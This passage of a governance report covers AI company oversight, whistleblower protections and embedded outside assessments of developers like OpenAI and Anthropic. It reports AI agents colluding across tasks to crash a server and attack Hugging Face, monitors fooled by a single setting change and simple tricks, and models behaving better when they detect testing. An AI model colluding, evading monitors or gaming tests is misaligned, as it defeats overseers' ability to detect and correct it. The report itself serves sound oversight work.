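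| Microsoft | Staff who assess the model and write a recommendation | Executives in charge of AI governance, or delegates | The board, in general terms | Not specified |
| xAI | A "risk owner" for each type of danger | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

There is less evidence that the companies kept these promises than that they made them, and it mostly comes from the companies themselves. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model had crossed a threshold for help with weapons. This shows that the policy affected how the model was released, but not whether anyone inside the company had argued for a delay. Apart from Kolter's testimony, there is little public evidence of an overseer correcting an executive's decision.

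### The November 2023 crisis at OpenAI

A powerful overseer can still fail because it lacks information. On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive. They said publicly that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no examples.

Helen Toner, one of the four, gave some in May 2024 on the podcast The TED AI Show. She said the board learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter, and that Altman had not told directors he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. She also said he had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so they could not know how well those processes worked.

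OpenAI's later leadership disputed this account. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after the crisis, wrote in The Economist that ChatGPT began as a research project, built on a model that had already been available for more than eight months. Executives may not have thought it important enough to bring to the board. If so, the problem was that only they could make that judgement. The current framework partly addresses this, because it covers major changes to how people can use an existing model, including significant new features, and the Safety Advisory Group rules on unclear cases.

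The directors' information about Altman himself was also second-hand. Ilya Sutskever, then the chief scientist and a director, testified in 2025 that he had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors. Much of its evidence, he said, came from one colleague, Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. He said the episode had taught him the importance of first-hand knowledge. Toner said the directors told almost nobody in advance except their lawyers, because they expected Altman to undermine them if he found out.

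The directors' secrecy kept the plan from leaking, but it also meant that nobody had prepared the staff or tested the case against Altman. Nearly all employees signed a letter threatening to leave, which complained that the board had given no written evidence for its allegations despite many requests. The directors had removed Altman for telling them too little, but they told the staff even less, and he returned within days. The staff might have backed him even if the board had explained itself, since many admired him and owned shares whose value was at risk, but the board gave them almost nothing to weigh against those reasons.

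The law firm WilmerHale then interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of the firm's findings in March 2024. The firm concluded that the board had acted within its authority but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It attributed the decision to a breakdown of trust rather than concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that the board had acted without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond. These findings don't settle Toner's complaint, because a director who can't rely on what management says about safety has lost trust in management and also has no way to find out whether there is a safety problem.

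Overseers can be uninformed even when executives conceal nothing, because the executives may not know either. In Not For Private Gain's account of the 2026 Hugging Face breach, a team at OpenAI noticed in May that AI agents on separate tasks were exchanging messages, but did not understand what it meant. On 27 June staff linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity test and advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI patched it and resumed testing three days later. After the agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

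The critics could not establish whether anyone had told the Safety and Security Committee about the earlier warning signs. The committee had the power to stop the tests throughout, but could not have used it without hearing about the warning signs. OpenAI could reduce this risk by listing events that staff must report to the committee within a day, such as an agent getting out of its test environment, even if nobody considers the event serious. The committee would also need a few technical employees of its own who could read the logs, which would only slightly increase the number of people with access.

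## Giving employees a way to raise safety concerns

A list of events that staff must report covers only the dangers the company anticipated. An employee worried about something else has to decide whom to tell. Executives find it harder to suppress a warning that reaches someone outside their control, but more information usually leaves the company that way.

### Six routes

A whistleblower is an insider who reports wrongdoing or danger to someone who can act on it, inside or outside the organisation. The table lists the main reporting routes, starting with the one closest to the employee.

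| Route | What leaves the company | What protects the employee | How it can fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manager | Nothing | Company policy and, for some concerns, the law | The manager made the decision or wants the launch |
| Safety team | Nothing | The same | The team agrees but can't stop the launch |
| Anonymous channel | Little, though an outside firm may host the report | Anonymity | The details reveal who wrote it, or the people who read it can't judge it |
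| Board | Little, since directors also have to keep secrets | Company policy and, for some concerns, the law | Part-time directors rely on the executives to tell them whether the warning is right |
| Regulator | Whatever the employee hands over, usually in confidence | The law, for the right kind of concern | The danger breaks no law, or nobody at the agency understands it |
| Press | Anything the journalist publishes | Very little in the US, and somewhat more in the EU | The story exposes a dangerous detail, or readers can't check it |

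Most concerns probably don't need to go beyond the first two rows. In its *Raising Concerns Policy*, revised in January, OpenAI (2026) tells staff that ordinary discussions about research and launches are often the best place for safety concerns, because judging them takes a lot of context. A colleague might explain an alarming test result in five minutes. But a manager who has promised a launch date has a reason to accept a weak explanation, and an employee who keeps objecting may suffer for it in ways that are hard to prove. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and that her objections had nothing to do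 with it. Neither outsiders nor most of her former colleagues can tell who is right.

According to OpenAI (2026), its anonymous hotline, the Integrity Line, has operated since April 2024. The compliance team that runs it can exchange messages with an employee without learning the employee's identity. However, employees are easier to identify when few people have access to the information they report. If a company restricts a test result to four people, a report that mentions the result has only four possible authors.

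When a safety concern arrives, OpenAI's compliance team asks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. If they are, the team can close the matter. Otherwise it can pass the concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. This process helps an employee who thinks the executives have missed something, but does little for one who thinks they have seen the evidence and are wrong to go ahead. In its policy, OpenAI promises people who report misconduct an update within 30 days, but it sets no deadline for safety concerns, so a review could finish after the launch.

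*OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) points out that OpenAI's policy gives staff no direct way to take an unresolved concern to the board's committee. The paper is by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports insiders at AI companies. Staff may go to a government authority, including Congress, without telling OpenAI, but the policy lists media leaks as misconduct that colleagues should report.

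AIWI warns that reporting internally can increase the risk of retaliation, citing research in which internal whistleblowers accounted for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. Most people report inside the company first, so the high share is less alarming than it looks. *AI Companies*, AIWI's call for developers to publish their policies, reports that three-quarters of the people who received whistleblower awards from the US Securities and Exchange Commission had first tried to resolve the problem internally. The Supreme Court's ruling in *Digital Realty* is a better reason for caution. The court held that the anti-retaliation rules of the Dodd-Frank Act, a law on financial wrongdoing, don't protect someone who tells only their employer.

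AIWI also examined six named whistleblowers in the technology industry. All of them tried internal channels first and then went outside the company, and every company changed something as a result. But all six cases became public, so the sample leaves out employees whose managers quietly fixed the problem and those who gave up.

### OpenAI's 2024 exit agreements

Until May 2024, people leaving OpenAI had a strong financial reason to keep quiet. Vox, as quoted by Futurism, had seen the agreement that the company asked them to sign, which forbade them to criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives or even admit that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity (shares they had already earned), which for many people was worth millions of dollars. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, put nearly $2 million at risk by refusing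 to sign, according to Sayidali and colleagues.

OpenAI already had confidentiality agreements to protect its secrets. Its ban on criticism by former employees went further, because it covered even criticism based only on public information, such as calling the company's safety testing poor. The ban protected OpenAI's reputation but added very little to its security.

Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces his statement, in which he also said that he had not known about the provision and should have. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* then reported that Altman and other senior executives had signed documents with such terms, which had been leaked. The threat could work even if OpenAI never carried it out, because departing employees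 could not know that it wouldn't.

OpenAI dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released former employees from it, except where both sides had promised not to criticise each other. In a survey of AI developers by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, OpenAI said that it now used such clauses only in mutual agreements (*Indicator Whistleblowing policies*, 2025). It also said that its confidentiality clauses could restrict some public statements but not reports to the company or to regulators.

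In July 2024, whistleblowers told the SEC that OpenAI's agreements could penalise staff for raising concerns with federal regulators and made them give up their right to whistleblower awards (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Whistleblowers*). In a letter published by Senator Schatz's office (2024), five senators asked whether OpenAI would stop excluding critics from tender offers, which are organised sales where employees of a private company can sell their shares for cash. An employee shut out of these sales would keep the shares but might wait years for the money.

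### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. All four signers who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. The letter asks AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. The company will not forbid criticism over risks, or punish it by interfering with money that people have already earned.
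2. Current and former employees will have a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
3. The company will support open criticism and let people raise concerns with the public as well as with those bodies, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. The company will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

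OpenAI replied that it agreed rigorous debate was crucial, and pointed to its hotline and its Safety and Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call*. These partly meet the second principle, but they don't include an independent expert organisation, and employees have to rely on OpenAI's assurance that the hotline is anonymous.

The letter claims that ordinary whistleblower protections are insufficient because they focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks are not yet regulated. This was largely right in 2024. Federal law protects only government employees when they report a "substantial and specific danger" that breaks no law. Sayidali and colleagues say most state laws protect only reports of legal violations, with New York an exception.

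California's general whistleblower law is fairly broad, but it also covers only reports of illegal conduct. LawAI, an institute that studies AI law, notes that the law protects private-sector employees who report a violation of any law or regulation, either to an agency or inside the company, and bars employers from adopting policies against whistleblowing. An OpenAI employee who believed in 2024 that the company was deceiving investors about safety could therefore have used the law, but it would not have protected an employee who reported a legal launch as reckless.

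The main objection to the letter's fourth principle, the most contested of the four, is that it would weaken confidentiality. In line with this objection, OpenAI distinguishes raising a concern from revealing a trade secret. It still prohibits employees from revealing trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures, citing the importance of its technology for US national security. Under the letter's principle, one employee could decide both that the other processes had failed and that publication was worth the harm. This is another case of the unilateralist's curse, since the employee most optimistic about publishing would act first. Executives might respond by telling fewer people about risks.

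The signers accepted that people should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily and, once an adequate anonymous process exists, should try it first. But they did not say who decides whether a process is adequate, and they did not exclude information that is dangerous in itself. The case for protecting someone is much stronger when they publish a memo showing that managers ignored a warning than when they publish the method for getting past a safeguard. A promise that covered only disclosures like the memo would give up little security.

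### What the companies' policies offer

Most of what outsiders know about the other developers' reporting rules comes from answers the companies gave the Future of Life Institute in November 2025. The table combines those answers with the policies published since then.

| Company | Is the policy public? | Who receives reports | Are contractors covered? | Outside reports protected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
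| OpenAI | Yes | Compliance, for safety concerns | Yes, but they should take some misconduct reports to their own employer first | To government authorities |
| Anthropic | Only the policy on breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy | By default, the Responsible Scaling Officer | Yes, according to the company | Broadly, according to the company |
| Google DeepMind | Google's code of conduct is; other policies are internal | Board members, ethics and compliance officers, lawyers, human resources or an outside party | Yes, through fewer channels | Broadly, according to the company |
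| xAI | No | Managers, lawyers, human resources or a regulator | Not stated | To regulators |
| Meta | No, as of January 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

In the survey, companies reported whether they protect disclosures to outsiders such as regulators, journalists and civil-society groups. OpenAI chose the broadest option, "Full", but added a note that its policy specifically protects disclosures to government agencies. Google DeepMind says it promises a final outcome within 90 days and lets staff go to regulators if it misses the deadline. This would be the best commitment of any company in the table, but outsiders can't read the policy.

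The companies also differ on what counts as a concern. Anthropic and Google DeepMind said that their policies explicitly cover misleading outsiders, such as regulators and evaluators, about AI capabilities. OpenAI did not tick that option, although its policy now invites reports of breaches of the Preparedness Framework and of gaps in its launch process. xAI ticked only violations of law, so its policy may not cover an employee's concern about a launch that is legal but dangerous.

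Anthropic's published policy is narrower than OpenAI's. AIWI says that the policy covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy and leaves other misconduct to policies that Anthropic has not released. It also seems to accept reports from research partners and organisations that evaluate Anthropic's models. Reports go by default to the Responsible Scaling Officer. Under the 2025 version of the scaling policy, this officer was one of the two people who made release decisions, so an employee who thought that a decision broke the rules would by default have reported it to someone who had made it. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists two other channels, an emergency alert system and a forum for suggesting safety improvements.

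AIWI considers OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive of any frontier developer's. It had sent OpenAI 13 recommendations on the previous version and judged that the new one at least partly addressed eight of them, though OpenAI said it was already revising the policy. AIWI also warns that company policies don't usually create rights employees can enforce in court, because standard American employment contracts let companies dismiss people at will.

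According to AIWI, none of these companies publishes how many reports it receives or what happens to them. AIWI also cites a study of 70 Dutch companies, 54% of which published statistics on whistleblowing cases. An AI developer could publish such statistics without revealing secrets, as long as the numbers were large enough not to identify anyone.

### Whether staff trust the channels

There is very little good evidence on this. AIWI interviewed current and former insiders at frontier developers and found that a large share did not know about or understand their company's reporting system. One respondent to its anonymous survey found it "uncomfortable to inquire" about the procedures. Another expected subtle consequences for using them but thought dismissal unlikely. A former insider said that managers automatically learned when someone took the company's whistleblowing training, which would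 discourage anyone considering a report.

AIWI does not say how many people it interviewed or surveyed, or how it chose them. People who are unhappy with their employer are more likely to talk to a whistleblowing charity, so the findings can't show how common distrust is.

A newer survey, which AIWI designed with Coventry University, was open in 2026 to staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft AI, xAI and Meta. Every question is optional, including which company the respondent works for. This helps protect respondents but makes the results harder to interpret. To exclude impostors, AIWI asks questions that only an insider should be able to answer. It also says it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey, although it promises "no metadata collection" on the same page. An anxious employee who notices this contradiction might decide not to respond.

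### The law, applied to one employee

Suppose an employee in San Francisco tests models for the company in the earlier hypothetical memo. The company reports in a published risk assessment that a new training method cut unauthorised actions from 6% of tasks to 2%. She believes the model has only learned to hide such actions from the test. Her manager disagrees, and the launch is in two weeks.

A tester's best protection is California's SB 53, in force since January 2026. The act protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which probably includes testers. It also requires developers to publish certain safety information. To be protected, a tester must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated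 the act. A catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

The first ground would be difficult for her, because an unauthorised action might only mean deleting a customer's files. The second is more promising. Sayidali and colleagues write that SB 53 protects safety disclosures only above the catastrophic threshold, but Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025) notes that the act also protects reports of violations. The act forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the company manages it. If the 2% figure supports a claim about either, she can report it without proving that she is right. The company has a defence if it made the statement reasonably and in good faith, so an honest mistake might not break the law.

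She can take this concern to California's attorney general, a federal authority, her manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. SB 53 does not protect her if she goes to a journalist. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and brief officers and directors on reports every quarter. AIWI found that OpenAI's policy did not mention the monthly updates or the quarterly briefings, although the company may provide them anyway.

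Her colleagues may have less protection. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed who is eligible. A product engineer who noticed the same problem may not be covered by SB 53, but could use California's general whistleblower law, because breaching SB 53 is a violation of law. A contractor who ran the same tests would be in a weaker position, since both laws protect employees.

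To explain her concern, the tester may have to describe how the training method works, which is a trade secret. The Defend Trade Secrets Act, a federal law from 2016, gives people immunity under trade-secret law if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, and do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. She therefore has immunity if she suspects that the assessment breaks SB 53, but probably not if she thinks only that the model is dangerous, which is the same gap that the Right to Warn signers complained about. She can also limit what she reveals, because one sentence about what the training penalised would be enough, as with the memo.

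EU law would protect an employee who worked in Dublin. The EU's whistleblower directive covers current and former employees, job applicants, contractors and suppliers. The European Commission's AI Office, which oversees the most capable models, opened a confidential reporting channel in November 2025, and the directive's protections were due to extend to breaches of the EU's AI Act from August 2026. The appendix to OpenAI's policy explains that EU law can also protect someone who goes to the press, but only if they have already reported the concern and appropriate action wasn't taken in time, or if they reasonably believe that the public faces an imminent or manifest danger, or that going to the authorities would lead to retaliation or the destruction of evidence. The directive concerns breaches of law, so a danger that the AI Act doesn't regulate may fall outside it.

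The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would help most when employees report dangers that involve no breach of the law. The bill, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect AI employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections, with contractors included, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Congress had passed neither when Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August. They support the bill, and Koch also leads AIWI, so much of the published analysis of these laws comes from the same group of advocates.

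Even under the proposed act, the tester would have to explain what harm the hidden actions could cause, because a misleading percentage is not dangerous in itself. AIWI advises anyone with a serious concern to see an independent lawyer before reporting it internally. Because the launch is two weeks away, she would need to see one quickly.

### Two resignations in autumn 2026

Some employees do not raise safety concerns publicly until they leave. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who worked on the first stage of training models at Anthropic and had previously been at OpenAI, announced on X that he was leaving the industry. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he said neither company was acting responsibly and both were racing towards AI that improves itself. He said their safety work was inadequate under the pressure of this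 race, though he did not call it fake. He also said that researchers who could see the dangers carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but said it did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". He was speaking for himself, but his reply was more informative than Coxon's post because he runs the work in question and was staying at Anthropic.

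David Robinson left OpenAI a few weeks later. He had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October, he wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from launch to launch left too little room for care. His main argument, which Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) relays from TechCrunch's report, is that OpenAI releases products, looks for problems and then improves its safeguards, which guarantees occasional failures. He argues that these failures grow as the models become more capable. In an interview for Simon's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), he repeated that the culture was broken. OpenAI replied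 that it continues to strengthen its safety and security practices.

In these accounts, neither man revealed a technical secret. Coxon disclosed his judgement of two employers and his colleagues' reasons for staying. Robinson disclosed his view of how OpenAI works, and his main example, the Hugging Face breach, was already public. That made their warnings safe to publish but hard to check, so readers have to decide how far to trust someone who was there. A regulator could do better by asking Robinson which launches were rushed and then demanding the records.

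The warnings still had some effect. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* cites a Semafor report that Coxon's resignation was a large part of the motivation for a bipartisan AI safety bill that three senators were negotiating. Robinson's essay also shows how OpenAI had changed since 2024, because under the old exit terms he could have lost his shares for publishing it.

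## Admitting outside assessors

Outsiders can't easily check David Robinson's claim that OpenAI rushes its launches, because most of the evidence is in the company's records. An embedded assessment would let a few outsiders examine that evidence. In such an assessment, independent evaluators work inside the developer, usually at its offices, with access to internal systems, documents and staff. Like whistleblowers, they may report things that executives would prefer to keep quiet, but the company has agreed to let them in and has some say in what they publish.

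### What tests from outside miss

Until recently, most outside assessors tested a nearly finished model by sending it requests over the internet and reading its replies. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists three problems with this. A model can do serious harm while staff are using it, long before its release. Many risks depend on the company's controls and habits as much as on the model. Models can also detect when they are being tested, and may then behave better than usual.

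Pre-launch tests of this kind would not have prevented the Hugging Face breach of July 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI said it did not intend for production. A pre-launch test would probably never have included that model. OpenAI's monitoring also had a gap that outsiders could not see. The company has reported that less than 0.1% of its internal agent traffic goes unmonitored, but *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that the monitors that read models' reasoning were not running on the cybersecurity tests that led to the breach.

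In March 2026, METR carried out the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems, at Anthropic. One staff member spent three weeks trying to defeat part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents. Changing a single setting made the system misidentify an agent's activity and so become much less likely to monitor it. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. The system also missed agents that other agents had launched, and simple tricks reliably fooled the monitors even when they were warned about the attack.

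Having assessors work on site can also be safer than giving them the same access remotely. A developer that grants deep access over the internet has to rely on the security of the assessor's network and passwords. In its own offices, it can require company laptops, log what assessors open and screen what they take away. Charnock and colleagues compare this with European Central Bank inspections, in which inspectors work in a lockable room and have read-only access to the bank's systems.

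Assessors who work in a company's office overhear conversations and see things unrelated to their task, so the company has less control over what they learn. Charnock and colleagues suggest seating assessors away from unrelated work and making them wait before they can join a competitor. They argue that with strong enough restrictions, an assessor might be less likely than an employee to take secrets to a rival, since many employees can change jobs immediately.

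At the illustrative leak rate used earlier, admitting a team of six outside assessors would raise the annual chance of a leak by at most 0.6 percentage points. That is a small risk to accept if they can see flaws that the staff miss.

### GovAI's seven questions

Most of the paper's authors work at GovAI, which researches AI governance. They argue that developers should start hosting embedded assessments now, because companies increasingly let their most capable models work on sensitive internal systems with little supervision. They also identify seven questions that a developer and an assessor have to settle.

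| Question | Main options | Recommendation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scope | Monitoring of internal agents, limits on what the agents can do, and whether models behave as intended | At least these three areas, and more later |
| Information gathering | Systems, staff and documents | All of them, with the same access as employees who do similar work |
| Duration | Fixed, flexible or continuous | Continuous |
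| Timing | When the developer chooses, at regular intervals, after certain events, or unannounced | Ongoing work, plus targeted investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| Terms of engagement | Access rights, security rules, independence and legal protections | Agree on all of these in advance |
| Disclosure | Nothing, a statement that the review took place, a summary, or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
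| Escalation | Nobody, a senior safety employee, the board or another overseer, or the government | A senior employee first, then an overseer for serious or unresolved concerns; later, the government if that fails |

The paper says a developer that refuses an assessor's request for information should give a specific reason. The developer could redact sensitive details from a report but not a finding that is merely unfavourable, and the assessor would say whether the redactions affect the conclusions. The developer would then publish which recommendations it intends to follow.

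Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a company that admits outside assessors might create evidence against itself. A US court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. While assessments are voluntary, a developer can avoid this risk by refusing them. Charnock and colleagues argue that developers mostly have to accept the risk, because an assessment that could not uncover wrongdoing would not reassure anyone. They also mention, though not among their main recommendations, an exit clause that could let a developer withdraw before publication. This would undermine the reassurance, because the developer would have most reason to withdraw when the findings were bad.

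The evidence for the proposal is still limited. METR's work at Anthropic shows that one person can find real flaws in three weeks, but it doesn't show how many incidents a permanent team would prevent. Few organisations can do this work, and if they assessed several companies continuously, they could have fewer staff for other tests.

### METR's investigation at OpenAI

The second embedded assessment followed the Hugging Face breach. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI between 29 July and 16 August 2026. The original plan was for two days, but OpenAI invited them back, first to run more experiments and ask how it had assembled the data, and then to examine a fuller set of records after they reported gaps.

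The investigators received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged. This was far too much for three people to read, so they had AI agents do most of the analysis. The analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5% of the agents in the breach. METR reports that the analysis agents made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about, and it could not rule out that they had lied. With more time, the investigators could have checked more of the work by hand.

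OpenAI also restricted the scope. It chose the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and the report answers seven questions about what the agents did and why. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure and the company's handling of the incident. The investigators could not query the main model involved. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigators to be able to run all the models involved, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour.

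The report is therefore much more informative about the agents than about the company. It explains how roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart came to cooperate, and how about 700 of them joined the attack. Its scope did not include why staff let the tests resume after the first warning signs, a question that matters more for judging how OpenAI makes decisions.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version. METR could describe the scope and terms of its work, and it stated on the first page that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. Readers can learn from such a statement how much the redactions matter without learning what they cover.

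It is hard to say what OpenAI changed because of the investigation, since the company was also conducting its own inquiry. OpenAI's own report drew partly on METR's work, and the company later extended its monitoring to more kinds of test. The clearest effect was that the public got an account of the breach that OpenAI had not written.

### What the companies have promised

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. Charnock and colleagues report that he meant an ongoing arrangement. Sam Altman then promised on 12 September that OpenAI would give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have expressed general support.

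Anthropic's progress since then is less publicly documented than OpenAI's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) mentions a recent outside report by METR on how Anthropic uses AI to speed up model development. The report raised concern about how close the top companies are to having AI build more powerful models by itself. Such an assessment is useful whether or not METR's staff did it on site, but it doesn't show that Anthropic has set up the ongoing arrangement Amodei promised.

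Charnock and colleagues name nobody from Google among the executives who support the idea. However, Google DeepMind has let the auditing organisation AVERI conduct an audit, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). An article on AVERI's site recommends conducting such audits in an enclave, a protected computing environment, as a compromise between sharing everything and sharing nothing. This could work well for questions that both sides have agreed in advance, but it would be less likely to reveal the kind of surprises that come from talking to staff.

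OpenAI published its own principles for outside assessments on 22 September. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that they rely on "safety cases", structured arguments that the company is adequately managing the risks of an activity. Each safety case must state its assumptions and the risk that remains. Assessors would check whether the evidence supports it and whether staff followed its conditions. This gives assessors specific claims to confirm or refute, but if the company writes the claims, it can leave out an awkward subject. Assessors also need time, then, to look for problems that the safety cases don't cover.

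### OpenAI's November pilot

On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their tasks differ considerably.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work inside OpenAI for four months. The team will study whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind such attempts. It will publish one report on training and another on testing, internal use and detection.

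METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed. METR will set its own priorities within the access OpenAI has agreed to. The two organisations also have a preliminary agreement on a separate assessment of OpenAI's monitors.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project, starting in early December, to review OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will have access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and to their raw reasoning. It expects to follow this with a fuller assessment in early 2027.

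Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, will help monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The project could still make the models safer, but it does less than the other three to help the public judge the company.

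OpenAI has published protocols for the pilot that cover a secure on-site environment, dispute resolution, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and a period for responsible disclosure before publication. According to Transluce's statement, its staff will use devices and a temporary workspace that OpenAI provides, and OpenAI must approve each staff member after screening for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Disputes over access or redactions go first to a contact at OpenAI and then to its executives and the board's Safety and Security Committee, though Transluce can also go to the committee directly.

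OpenAI's principles from September give developers time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay makes sense for a flaw that someone could exploit, like the one METR found at Anthropic. There is less reason to delay a finding that managers ignored a warning.

These terms are more open than those OpenAI used a year earlier. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) quotes from contracts that required assessors to get the company's written approval before publishing and made the contract terms confidential. In the pilot, Transluce has editorial control of its report, and both Transluce and Apollo can explain the conditions they worked under. Transluce will also disclose which requests for access OpenAI declined.

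Altman's pledge specified a level of access but not a full set of terms. The table compares the pilot with what a safety researcher employed by the company would normally have.

| GovAI's question | What employee-like access would mean | OpenAI's pilot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scope | Whatever staff doing similar work can examine | Alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, with a separate task for each assessor |
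| Information gathering | Internal systems, documents, messages and colleagues | Selected models, records and staff, but not internal Slack messages |
| Duration | No fixed end | Six weeks for Transluce and four months for Apollo |
| Timing | Present when problems arise | Periods agreed in advance |
| Terms of engagement | A salary from the company and a duty of confidentiality | No payment for Transluce, but OpenAI approves its staff and decides on extra access |
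| Disclosure | Normally no right to publish | Public reports, after OpenAI has had a chance to request redactions |
| Escalation | Managers, the compliance team and, at their discretion, the board's committee | For Transluce, OpenAI's executives and the committee, including directly |

The pilot falls short of the pledge in the first four rows. In the last two, Transluce has more freedom than an employee, since it can publish its findings and take a dispute directly to the board's committee. Employee-like access alone would not achieve what GovAI wants, because even an assessor with full access would not help the public if it couldn't publish anything.

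### The dispute over access

Transluce itself says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot and the choice of assessors but says the pilot does not meet Altman's commitment. He notes that OpenAI presented it as fulfilling a different promise, made under an agreement called the White House Accord, and did not mention the September pledge. He also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers find the conditions unacceptable.

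Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem to have permission to talk to employees. Apollo's team can talk freely only to staff on an approved list. If anyone else approaches the team, it has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx said employees help assessors find their blind spots, and criticised the lack of access to Slack, where staff discuss their work.

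OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It said assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said the company was giving them deep access to the tools and models that matter most for checking its main safety claims. OpenAI applies the same need-to-know principle to its own staff.

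OpenAI has a good reason not to give assessors full access to Slack, because internal messages mix safety discussions with product plans and training methods. It could instead let them search only the channels about safety. The rule on conversations is harder to justify, because Apollo will already see training data and unreleased models, which would be worth more to a thief than most of what an employee might say. The rule helps OpenAI keep conversations within the agreed scope, but it also means an employee who wants to criticise the company has to let the company know first.

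Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which would matter a great deal in an incident. Under that rule, METR could not have published its findings about the model behind most of the Hugging Face agents. If companies keep their best models for internal use, as Stix and colleagues expect, this restriction could hide the most important results.

### From a remark to a public report

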